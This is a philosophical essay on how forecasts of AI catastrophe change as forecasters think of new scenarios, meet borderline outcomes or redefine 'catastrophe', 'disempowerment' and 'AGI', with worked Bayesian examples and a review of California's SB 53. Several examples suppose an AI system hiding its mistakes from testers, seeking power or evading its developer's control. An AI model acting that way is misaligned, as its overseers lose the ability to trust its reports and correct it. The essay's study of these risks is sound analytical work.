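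Suppose you first assigned a probability of 0.5 each to a film being a thriller or a comedy. You are now 80 percent confident that its dialogue is easy, and you think that 70 percent of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Your probability that it is a thriller should now be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62.

One could object that this only corrects sloppy reasoning. You knew about the owner all along, so you should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller, from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference but not all of it. Until you thought of the difficulty of the dialogue, nothing connected the owner's character to the genre. They also reject a two-step account, in which your awareness first grows with the ratios unchanged and you then learn something, because they see nothing that would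 prompt the second step.

The same can happen to a forecaster. Suppose they realise that either companies or governments might build the most powerful systems, a distinction that divides both C and not-C. They already believe that governments tend to take over technologies with military uses, and that secret projects are more dangerous than public ones, but they had never applied these beliefs to AI. They now give governments a 0.7 chance of building the systems, and put the probability of catastrophe at 0.16 if governments build them and 0.08 if companies do. The probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.136, although nobody has described a new route to catastrophe.

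New ideas can also eliminate old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the 2013 theory to allow for this. If the forecaster thinks of a cheap defence and becomes convinced that misuse can't cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe from misuse falls from 0.04 to zero. If takeover and not-C keep their ratio, the probability of C falls to 0.06 / 0.96, or 0.0625.

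It is hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. *Unforeseen Evidence* argues that becoming aware of something can itself provide information, and that even when it doesn't, the person may have taken in other information by the time anyone asks for their new credence. So a survey that found a higher P(doom) after a scenario became famous would not show that the scenario itself was the reason.

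### Where the 0.10 came from

A forecaster might have begun with 0.10 for catastrophe as a whole and then divided it into 0.06 for takeover and 0.04 for misuse. The estimate for C then doesn't depend on which routes are listed, so the laboratory accident is like the Stonehenge design. If the forecaster assigns the accident a fifth of C, the other two routes lose 0.02 between them, and C stays at 0.10.

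Alternatively, the forecaster might have estimated takeover and misuse separately and added them up, in which case the total left out the accident. If the accident gets 0.05 and everything else shrinks by 5 percent to make room, C rises from 0.10 to 0.145. If the forecaster instead thinks of a new way to survive and gives that 0.05, C falls to 0.095.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Accident | C | not-C |
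|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.06 | 0.04 | not considered | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| New route, C anchored | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| New route, C built up | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.855 |
| New way to survive | 0.057 | 0.038 | not considered | 0.095 | 0.905 |

The forecaster doesn't have to shrink every probability in proportion. If there were good reasons for putting takeover at 0.06, thinking of a laboratory accident may not weaken them. The whole 0.05 for the accident should then come from not-C, which would raise the probability of C to 0.15.

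Proportional shrinking also makes the result depend on the order in which ideas arrive. Suppose the forecaster thinks of ten new routes to catastrophe and then ten new ways to survive, giving each a probability of 0.05 when it comes up. The probability of catastrophe rises to 0.46 and then falls to 0.28. If the ten ways to survive come first, it falls to 0.06 and then rises to 0.44. Hill raises the general worry that people who become aware of the same things in a different order might end up with different beliefs. Asking what the forecaster would have said at the start avoids this, because all twenty scenarios are then weighed together.

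Most estimates of AI risk seem more like the flat example than the coin example. Dung's lower bound and the survival-story method both build up C from particular scenarios, so either result should change when someone finds a missing scenario, such as a future with many rival AI systems.

A general argument could anchor C. A programmer who expects a new program to fail on its first run doesn't become more pessimistic on hearing of another kind of bug, because the expectation never depended on a list of bugs. Someone who thinks that AI goes badly by default could treat new routes to catastrophe the same way. But the programmer has seen hundreds of first runs, while the argument about AI depends on a model that many people reject. A base rate could also anchor C, but Alexander's objection applies, since the rate depends on which past cases one counts. People accept that the coin is fair whatever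 they think about the designs, and the case of AI has no comparable point of agreement.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with an outcome that is much easier to define. A reactor's core either suffers damage or doesn't, but nobody can be sure of having listed every cause. To estimate how often core damage will happen, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of failures that could lead to it.

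Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides uncertainty from lack of knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as failure rates, and model uncertainty concerns the choice between ways of representing the plant. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. A draft of the guidance gives two examples of such omissions: phenomena that nobody has recognised yet, and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed way to model.

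"Core damage or no core damage" covers both examples, but the estimate doesn't, because analysts calculate it by adding up the frequencies of known causes. If known causes would produce four cases of core damage in every 100,000 years of operation, discovering a cause that would produce one more raises the estimate to five. Discoveries of this kind can only raise the estimate, as with Dung's lower bound. The NRC's advice on completeness uncertainty includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so plants can respond to problems that the original estimate left out.

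Estimates can also change a great deal when the outcome is clearly defined and stays the same. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compares two plants in Tennessee, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which have the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident. After "some recalculations", it was only twice as likely. The group also describes two plants built as identical twins, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas, where some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. These figures don't measure completeness uncertainty, because recalculating need not involve discovering a new cause.

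Nuclear engineers have an advantage over AI forecasters because they can estimate the frequency of core damage from precursors, which are incidents that could have developed into something worse. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) do this in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They argue that risk assessments are weak at giving the overall level of risk and that statistical experience is the best complement to them. Precursor data partly constrains the estimate of total risk, because a near miss counts even if nobody had listed its cause. In a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that accidents such as Fukushima naturally make people ask whether model-based assessments are needed at all.

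AI forecasters could count near misses too, but they would have to agree on how close each incident came to a catastrophe. That would be harder for them than for nuclear engineers, who can compare their near misses with reactors that did melt down.

### The same evidence, different conclusions

Anchoring C protects it from new scenarios, but it doesn't settle how C should respond to evidence. By Bayes' rule, the credence in C after learning E is

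P(C|E) = P(E|C) P(C) / [P(E|C) P(C) + P(E|not-C) P(not-C)]

The forecaster therefore needs to know P(E|not-C), the probability of the evidence if there is no catastrophe. Not-C contains very different futures, and P(E|not-C) averages the probability of the evidence across them, weighted by how likely each future is given not-C.

Let E be the discovery that an advanced AI system has been hiding its mistakes from its testers, and suppose that P(E|C) is 0.8. Not-C contains two kinds of future: those where AI systems are easy to control, in which E has a probability of 0.2, and those where they are hard to control but humanity survives, in which E has a probability of 0.8. If the easy futures make up nine tenths of not-C, P(E|not-C) is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.26, and the forecaster's credence in C rises from 0.10 to about 0.25. If each kind makes up half of not-C, P(E|not-C) is 0.5 and the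 credence rises only to about 0.15.

| Share of not-C in which AI is easy to control | Probability of E if not-C | C after learning E |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Nine tenths | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All four forecasters gave C a credence of 0.10 beforehand, so they would have seemed to agree to anyone who knew only that number. The first had never considered that humanity might survive alongside AI systems that are hard to control. After thinking of this possibility, the forecaster could keep a credence of 0.10 in C and still have to react quite differently to the next piece of evidence.

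The shares within each half also change as evidence comes in. When the forecaster in the second row learns E, the hard-to-control futures go from 10 percent of not-C to about 31 percent, because they made E more likely. If a second discovery of the same kind follows, with the same probabilities and no other connection to the first, it should raise C to about 0.42. Someone who tracked only C and not-C, and kept using 0.26 as the probability of such a discovery given not-C, would get 0.51. So even a person who cares only about the two-way probability has to track the shares within each half to update it correctly.

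### Is this just learning?

A defender of the two-way split can reply that none of this counts against it, because credences should change when people learn things. A weather forecast isn't worthless just because the chance of rain rose from 30 to 60 percent overnight. A forecaster who thinks of a laboratory accident and raises C to 0.145 now understands the risk better, and the split helped them classify the accident.

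I think this reply is right about many of these cases, including the cinema owner. But ordinary learning, unlike neglect, shouldn't shift your credence in a predictable direction. Someone who expects to give C a higher credence after thinking harder, and who trusts that future judgement, should raise their credence now. Pettigrew derives a weaker requirement, that your current credence should be some weighted average of the credences you might come to have. He admits that this rules out very little, because it allows any weights. The stronger requirement weights each possible future credence by how likely you think you are to come to have it.

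Suppose the forecaster gives each new scenario 0.05 and shrinks everything else in proportion. A new route to catastrophe raises C from 0.10 to 0.145, and a new way to survive lowers it to 0.095. These average to 0.10 only if the forecaster expects one new scenario in ten to be a catastrophe. If they expect half of them to be, the average is 0.12, so 0.10 is too low by their own expectations. Raising C to 0.12 doesn't solve the problem, because the same reasoning applies to any value below 0.5.

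That would be a strange reason to put the chance of catastrophe at one half. If Cowen is right that destruction is easy to describe, people may imagine many disasters for that reason alone. A forecaster who expects this should give each new disaster much less credence than each new way to survive. If half of all new scenarios are disasters and each new way to survive gets 0.05, each new disaster should get about 0.006 to keep C at 0.10 on average.

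## Whether redefining a term changes what the probability is about

A two-way split covers every future only if each one either is or isn't a catastrophe, and some futures are hard to classify. Suppose people come to leave nearly every important decision to AI systems. They could overrule the systems but never do, and they live comfortably. Two people might agree about every detail of this outcome and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. If a forecaster later decides that it is one, it becomes unclear whether their earlier probability of catastrophe was about the same event.

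### Borderline outcomes

Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), gives the example of Joe, who is moderately rich. Suppose we know so much about Joe's income, assets and debts that no further information of that kind would help us decide whether he is rich. Field thinks there is then no fact of the matter. This differs from a fact that nobody can discover, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole. If AI killed everyone, that would be a fact even though nobody would be left to confirm it. Whether comfortable dependence is a catastrophe may be more like whether Joe is rich.

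Field discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument against this view. Either Joe is rich or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there must be a fact about whether he is rich. The same reasoning would show that every possible future is either definitely a catastrophe or definitely not one.

Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness that accepts "Joe is rich or he isn't" but denies that one of the two halves must be true. It says that a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. "Catastrophe" could be made precise so that it includes comfortable dependence on AI, or so that it doesn't. Either way, "this outcome is a catastrophe or it isn't" is true. But "this outcome is a catastrophe" is true on one version and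 false on the other, so nothing settles whether the outcome is a catastrophe.

Field proposes that credences in a vague claim and its negation may sum to less than 1. In effect, the credence in a vague claim is the credence that it is definitely true. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.10 to outcomes that are clearly catastrophic, 0.15 to comfortable dependence and 0.75 to outcomes that are clearly fine. If C is the claim that the outcome is catastrophic, the forecaster has a credence of 0.10 in C and 0.75 in not-C. The missing 0.15 shows how far they regard the question as unsettled, though they can still be certain of "C or not-C".

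This breaks the rule that credences in the cells of a partition must sum to 1, but the betting argument for that rule assumes that exactly one bet pays out. Someone who sells a £1 ticket on C for 10p and another on not-C for 75p takes in 85p. If one ticket must pay out, they lose 15p for certain. If neither pays out in borderline cases, they have a 0.85 chance of losing 15p and a 0.15 chance of keeping the 85p, so they break even on average.

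Field's account fits the feeling that wondering about borderline cases is pointless. Dietz, who raises several objections to the account, gives the example that if it is indefinite whether Alfred is bald, there seems no point in thinking about whether he is. Other philosophers hold that credence should match how close a claim comes to being definitely true, which would mean a credence of 0.5 in a typical borderline case.

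*Indeterminacy and Triviality* examines a plausible principle that makes this alternative hard to defend. The principle is that nobody should be certain of a vague claim without also being certain that it is definitely true. If you learned C, you would be certain of C, and therefore certain that C was definitely true. If your present credences reflect what you would think on learning C, none of your credence in C can come from borderline outcomes. The same goes for not-C, so you end up with Field's numbers.

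| How the forecaster treats comfortable dependence | C | not-C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled, as Field suggests | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.175 | 0.825 | 1 |
| A catastrophe by definition | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Not a catastrophe by definition | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

All four forecasters have the same expectations about what will happen.

### Waismann's cat

A forecaster could handle a known borderline case by adding a rule for it, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no set of rules could cover every case. He called this feature of concepts *Porosität*, or porosity. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces the English term "open texture" to Waismann's 1945 paper "Verifiability".

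Waismann was attacking the idea that a statement is meaningful only if one could verify it conclusively. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, and you go and look at it, touch it and make it purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life in conditions where an ordinary cat would stay dead, you could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle which. In another of Waismann's examples, a substance passes all the usual tests for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

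Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that rules can't settle every case because we can't imagine every situation they might apply to. This is different from ordinary vagueness. "Rich" has borderline cases today, while "cat" could be clear for every animal anyone has met and still be unsettled for one that nobody has imagined. Similarly, it's unclear whether "human extinction" would cover a future in which everyone willingly copied their mind into a computer and the last biological human then died peacefully of old age. A forecaster can add a rule for that case, but there will be others the forecaster hasn't thought of.

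*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. These are different problems for a forecaster. A forecaster who wrongly believes that people can still overrule the AI systems is mistaken about the world, and more evidence could correct the mistake. But more evidence wouldn't help a forecaster who knows everything about comfortable dependence and can't decide whether to call it a catastrophe.

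### Moving the boundary

Suppose a forecaster gives C a credence of 0.10 before anyone has thought of comfortable dependence, and years later people start living that way. The forecaster might say that this was obviously a catastrophe and that they had warned of a 10 percent chance of one, or that it obviously wasn't and that they had been 90 percent confident of avoiding one. A critic can charge that, either way, the forecaster drew the boundary after seeing the outcome and then treated the old credence as if it had always used that boundary.

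If the critic is right, the meaning of the word has changed, and the forecaster is presenting this conceptual change as part of an old belief. The two-way split makes the change easy to miss because, wherever the forecaster puts the boundary, every outcome is still either a catastrophe or not, and the two probabilities still sum to 1.

Something similar happened in astronomy. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an object beyond Neptune that they thought was larger than Pluto, and some people called it the tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Suppose someone said in 2000 that there was a 30 percent chance of finding a tenth planet within a decade. They had foreseen a discovery like Eris, but whether their prediction came true depends on which definition of "planet" we use.

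### Was the boundary fixed all along?

One reply is that the word's extension, the set of things it applies to, never changed, and people only found out what was in it. This is plausible for gold, because many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think that "gold" always applied to whatever had the same underlying nature as familiar samples. Those samples turned out to be made of atoms with 79 protons, so Waismann's radioactive substance was gold all along if its atoms had 79 protons, and otherwise it never was. But catastrophes don't have a common inner structure that scientists could discover.

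Even scientific terms don't always have a fixed extension. Field points out that people before Newton did not distinguish weight from mass. They used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where more mass means more weight. But a rock on the Moon can have more mass and less weight than a boulder on Earth. Field concludes that there is no fact about whether such a rock is heavier than the boulder in the old sense. If someone before Newton had a credence of 0.8 that the rock was heavier, there is likewise no fact about whether that credence concerned mass or weight. Newton's term "mass" turned out to be unsettled in the same way when Einstein's physics separated two properties it might have meant.

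Field discusses the philosopher Stephen Leeds, who accepts that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that terms in our own can be. Field finds this hard to believe, because physicists already suspect that some terms in their current theory of gravity will need replacing. Forecasters can easily see that someone else's forecast from ten years ago was unclear about an outcome that has since become familiar, but they should be as suspicious of their own terms as physicists are of theirs.

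Williamson holds that even vague words have exact boundaries, though we can't know where they are. Field calls this view "beyond belief". Even if Williamson is right, the forecaster can't know that the new boundary matches the old one, so they aren't entitled to choose a boundary and keep the 0.10. They should treat the boundary's location as another uncertainty. If they think it 50 percent likely that comfortable dependence was always a catastrophe, their credence in C should be 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.175.

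### Are they different propositions?

The critic can also take this objection too far. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you, and you become less confident. One could insist that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition now that you have thought of the party, but that would mean you never changed your mind about anything.

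Defenders of Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth should preserve the ratios between old credences, could use this move to explain away counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson call it "rather ad hoc" and say that it makes the rule much less interesting. Mahtani goes further, arguing that the rule would have no content at all if every change in awareness produced a new set of propositions. The same problem would affect any rule for changing beliefs, because such a rule has to compare an earlier credence in something with a later credence in the same thing. If all propositions were new, a forecaster could go from 0.10 to 0.90 on hearing of one minor scenario, and nobody could call it an overreaction.

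Steele and Stefánsson hold instead that the proposition stays the same while the person's understanding of it changes. In their example from physics, nineteenth-century scientists considered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Einstein's special theory of relativity changed how confident they were that it didn't. It would be odd to say that they had been considering a different question before.

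That is convincing for light and for the affair, because the new possibility doesn't put the boundary in doubt. Nobody thinks that planning a party counts as having an affair. With comfortable dependence, people disagree about the boundary itself, and Steele and Stefánsson's model offers little help because it represents a proposition only by the possibilities that go with it, not by its meaning. Once the forecaster has thought of comfortable dependence, one proposition includes it and another doesn't, but the two match on everything the forecaster had considered before, so the model can't identify which one the 0.10 was about. A forecaster who has quietly moved the boundary can therefore also claim that the proposition is the same and only their understanding of it has changed.

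### Choosing which proposition inherits the number

Roussos leaves it to the reasoner to match old propositions with new ones, and advises doing so conservatively, disturbing earlier reasoning as little as possible. Let C1 be catastrophe defined to exclude comfortable dependence, and C2 be catastrophe defined to include it. A forecaster who reached a probability of 0.10 by studying how AI systems might seize power and how people might misuse them should match the old C with C1, because none of that reasoning was about people living comfortably. Another forecaster might have reasoned that any permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe, and that there was a 10 percent chance of one. If this forecaster thinks comfortable dependence would become permanent, the conservative choice is C2, because their reasoning already applied to this way of losing control even though they had never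 imagined it.

The credence can still change from 0.10 when C is matched with C2. If comfortable dependence alone deserves 0.15, then C2 deserves at least 0.15, and the second forecaster's estimate was too low. This gives the first forecaster no reason to revise their own estimate.

This is the most useful of the replies because a critic can check it by asking what the forecaster's original reasons were and whether they apply to the new outcome. But that requires a record of the reasons. Someone who published only "10 percent" can choose either match afterwards and call it conservative. Roussos describes his proposal as partial, and conservatism can't settle a case on which the earlier reasoning had no bearing.

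### Can a term change without changing the subject?

Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that tries to improve concepts. One of its central problems goes back to P. F. Strawson's criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson objected that this changes the subject instead of answering the original question. Herman Cappelen, who helped develop the survival-story method, has argued in separate work that people can keep talking about the same topic even when the set of things a word applies to changes.

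This seems right about planets. The astronomers who voted in 2006 were discussing the same topic as before, and they had reasons to think the new definition was better. Likewise, people who widen "catastrophe" to include comfortable dependence can still be discussing whether AI will turn out badly. They may have realised the old definition left out something they cared about.

But two claims about the same topic can have different probabilities, as "The Earth will warm by two degrees" and "the Earth will warm by four degrees" do. The person who bet on a tenth planet could win under one definition and lose under the other, even if astronomers agreed that both were definitions of "planet". So this reply can justify a new definition, but not the use of the old probability for it.

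### Separating learning from redefinition

A forecaster who changes definitions can say how much of the change in the headline probability comes from the definition. Let P1 stand for their earlier credences and P2 for their later ones. Then

P2(C2) − P1(C1) = [P2(C1) − P1(C1)] + [P2(C2) − P2(C1)]

The first bracket is the change in credence under the old definition, which is what the forecaster has learned about C1. The second is the difference between today's credences under the two definitions. P2(C1) cancels when the two brackets are added, so they always sum to the total change.

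Suppose the forecaster initially gives C1 a probability of 0.10 and still does today. They then widen the definition to include comfortable dependence, to which they give 0.15. The headline probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Because the probability of C1 hasn't changed, the whole increase comes from the definition. If they would always have given comfortable dependence 0.15, their beliefs about the world haven't changed.

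| What changed | P1(C1) | P2(C1) | P2(C2) | Learning | Redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Beliefs only (C2 is the same as C1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | −0.06 | +0.15 |

The forecasters in the first two rows would report the same increase, from 10 to 25 percent. The forecaster in the last row would report that the chance of catastrophe had nearly doubled, even though they had become much less worried about everything they used to call a catastrophe.

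The formula has two limitations. It measures the effect of the new definition with today's credences, so it can count some learning as redefinition. Suppose the forecaster had thought of comfortable dependence at the start and given it only 0.05. The rise from 0.05 to 0.15 is a change of belief about the world, but the formula puts it all in the second bracket. One could use the earlier credences instead:

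P2(C2) − P1(C1) = [P2(C2) − P1(C2)] + [P1(C2) − P1(C1)]

This gives 0.10 for learning and 0.05 for redefinition. However, it requires an earlier credence in C2, which someone who had never thought of comfortable dependence may not have had.

The more serious limitation is that both versions assume the old definition settled whether comfortable dependence counts as a catastrophe. If it didn't, P2(C1) could be 0.10 or 0.25, depending on how one reads that definition. The increase is all redefinition at 0.10 and all learning at 0.25, so the forecaster shouldn't report either split as a fact. They can report 0.10 for clear catastrophes and a separate 0.15 for an outcome that the original definition didn't settle, which is close to what Field recommends.

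Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they change how they measure something like unemployment, and they sometimes publish the old and new series side by side for a while. Forecasters could likewise publish probabilities of catastrophe under both the old and new definitions. This would take little work if they had written down the old definition.

### The 51st victim

Forecasters could avoid many of these disputes by choosing a sharp definition in advance. California did this in SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising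 from a single incident".

The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

An escaped model that kills 51 people in one incident clearly meets the definition, but the definition handles slow or diffuse harm badly. Suppose an AI system escapes control and causes 10,000 unconnected accidents over several years, each killing one person. No single incident has more than 50 victims, so on the natural reading all 10,000 deaths fall on the "not" side. The gradual weakening of institutions that worries Kate Vredenburgh would also fall on that side, unless it ended in an incident that met the other conditions. Even human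 extinction could fall outside the definition if it happened slowly enough. Comfortable dependence would also fall outside it, since nobody is hurt.

The word "foreseeable" has a similar effect. A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it, but a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen is not a catastrophic risk under this law. A forecaster who borrowed the definition would therefore put the most surprising disasters in not-C.

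The boundary also moved while legislators were working on the bill. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes the July 2025 draft. It set the threshold at more than 100 people, but it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and it included models that assist in a cyberattack. Some foreseeable events would have changed sides between July and September:

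| Event | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped model kills 70 people in one incident | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A model acting alone steals $2 billion through thousands of small thefts in one scheme | Catastrophic | Probably not |
| Hackers direct a model throughout a cyberattack that kills 200 people | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |

The enacted definition is wider than the draft in some ways and narrower in others. Someone who gave a probability for "catastrophe as SB 53 defines it" in July and again in October would have been forecasting two different events, even if they had learned nothing new about AI in between.

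The enacted definition is also less precise than its numbers suggest. People can disagree about what counts as a serious injury, a material contribution or meaningful oversight. "Arising from a single incident" could also be read as limiting only the property damage and not the deaths, although this reading is less natural because the list of things the model must do belongs to the same phrase. The act also defines the term a second time, for whistleblowers. That version, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so harm from a developer's smaller models can count there but not in the main part of the law.

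Some vagueness is worth keeping. *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy* argues that a language in which every word had a precise extension would be hard to learn and inconvenient to use. A law needs more precision, since companies must know when their duties apply. SB 53 also covers some smaller harms separately, by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone. Its definition of catastrophic risk may be reasonable for a law about what developers must publish, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will go badly needs a different one.

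Legislators can also change a sharp definition. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating terms such as "frontier model", though not "catastrophic risk". In November 2026 the Governor of California backed recommendations that would give the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement presented this as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a bill introduced that December, would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself. Suppose a forecaster uses the legal definition, gives a probability of 0.10 to the harms it already covers, and gives another 0.15 to recursive self-improvement that leads to none of them. Their probability of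 catastrophe would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 on the day the bill took effect.

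## How "disempowerment" and "AGI" have been defined in AI forecasts

Forecasters choose their own definitions of "disempowerment" and "AGI", and two forecasters who use the same word often define it differently. For example, people could slowly lose their influence over governments and economies to AI systems, without any attack. Some forecasters would put this outcome in C and others in not-C.

### Losing power without an attack

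Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. The fifth is that power-seeking by AI systems scales to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. He raised his estimate of the chance that all six are true from about 5 percent in April 2021 to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The premises stayed the same, so the increase reflects a change in how likely he thought they were, not in how he defined the outcome.

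Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate includes cases where an AI system gains power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services, but only if problems with its objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. The estimate excludes cases where companies and voters hand over one decision after another to AI systems that do exactly what they are told, even if the resulting loss of influence is permanent. It also excludes futures in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI systems.

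He treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate steps, and concedes that someone could accept the first and doubt the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes up this doubt, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of existential catastrophe. A leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking uses none of these notions. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, an ability that an agent might want for entirely selfless reasons. Someone who argues from "AI systems will seek power" in this sense to "AI systems will disempower humanity" has changed the meaning of "power".

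In their work on survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues count extinction and near-extinction as doom, along with a loss of autonomy, in which people "lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny". They don't count futures in which AI systems merely take over politics, since people might still have a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. A slow loss of influence is therefore in not-C if it stops at politics, and in C if people can no longer run their own lives.

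Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world against everyone's wishes, then leave people alone to garden and raise children. Carlsmith would count this as the disempowerment of humanity, while Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival. Because of this difference, a reader can't directly compare Cappelen and colleagues' P(doom) with Carlsmith's 5 percent.

Both invite readers to substitute their own definitions. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that those who care more about catastrophe in general could replace P(doom) with "P(gloom)", the chance that AI kills millions of people or more. The argument may still hold after this substitution, but the numbers would change. A technical plateau saves humanity because no AI system becomes powerful enough to destroy it, but a system too weak to do that might still kill millions. Gloom can also occur without doom, as in an AI disaster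 that kills ten million people, and doom can occur without gloom, as in a world where nobody dies but nobody can make a meaningful choice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is mainly about the slow loss of human influence. It argues that AI will outcompete people in the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on. As these systems come to depend less on people, people become less able to keep them in line with human values. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. The paper regards a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe, so that outcome belongs in C.

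This is a finer description of an old idea. Someone who worried in 2021 that humanity might be permanently disempowered could recognise it as another way for that to happen. But it isn't a finer description of the event to which Carlsmith gave 5 percent, because he specified the cause as well as the outcome. He acknowledged that AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in other ways.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, apply the term "disempowerment" to individuals. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found, for example, that some users sent romantic messages it had written and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

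Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could seldom see what users did next. They found the most common severe form, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations positively more often than usual.

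Situational disempowerment differs from the loss of human influence, and either can occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. Similarly, humanity could lose all influence over its future without being situationally disempowered, as long as people saw clearly what had happened. Anyone with a false belief is also situationally disempowered to some extent, so if "catastrophe" meant situational disempowerment, C would have come true long before AI.

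Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the difference, describing gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the individual kind. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual disempowerment could contribute to gradual disempowerment, because teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone before AI competes by itself. If what these teams produce doesn't reflect human values, the economy and culture could start to drift away from those values.

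Surveys of researchers leave more of the definition to the respondent. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), surveys in 2016 and 2019 asked machine learning researchers to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents could put a slow loss of influence in the worst or second-worst category, or in one of the good ones if they trusted the AI systems. Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording includes a slow loss of influence if it is severe enough, but respondents have to decide what counts as severe enough.

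| Source | What counts as C | A slow loss of influence without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly everyone by power-seeking AI | C if AI systems sought the power, otherwise not-C |
| AI Impacts surveys | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | Depends on the respondent |
| Cappelen and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | Not-C, unless people also lose control of their own lives |
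| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Permanent loss of human influence over society | C |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions (if one used their definition for C) | Not-C by itself |

### How far the wording moves the numbers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers. Most estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

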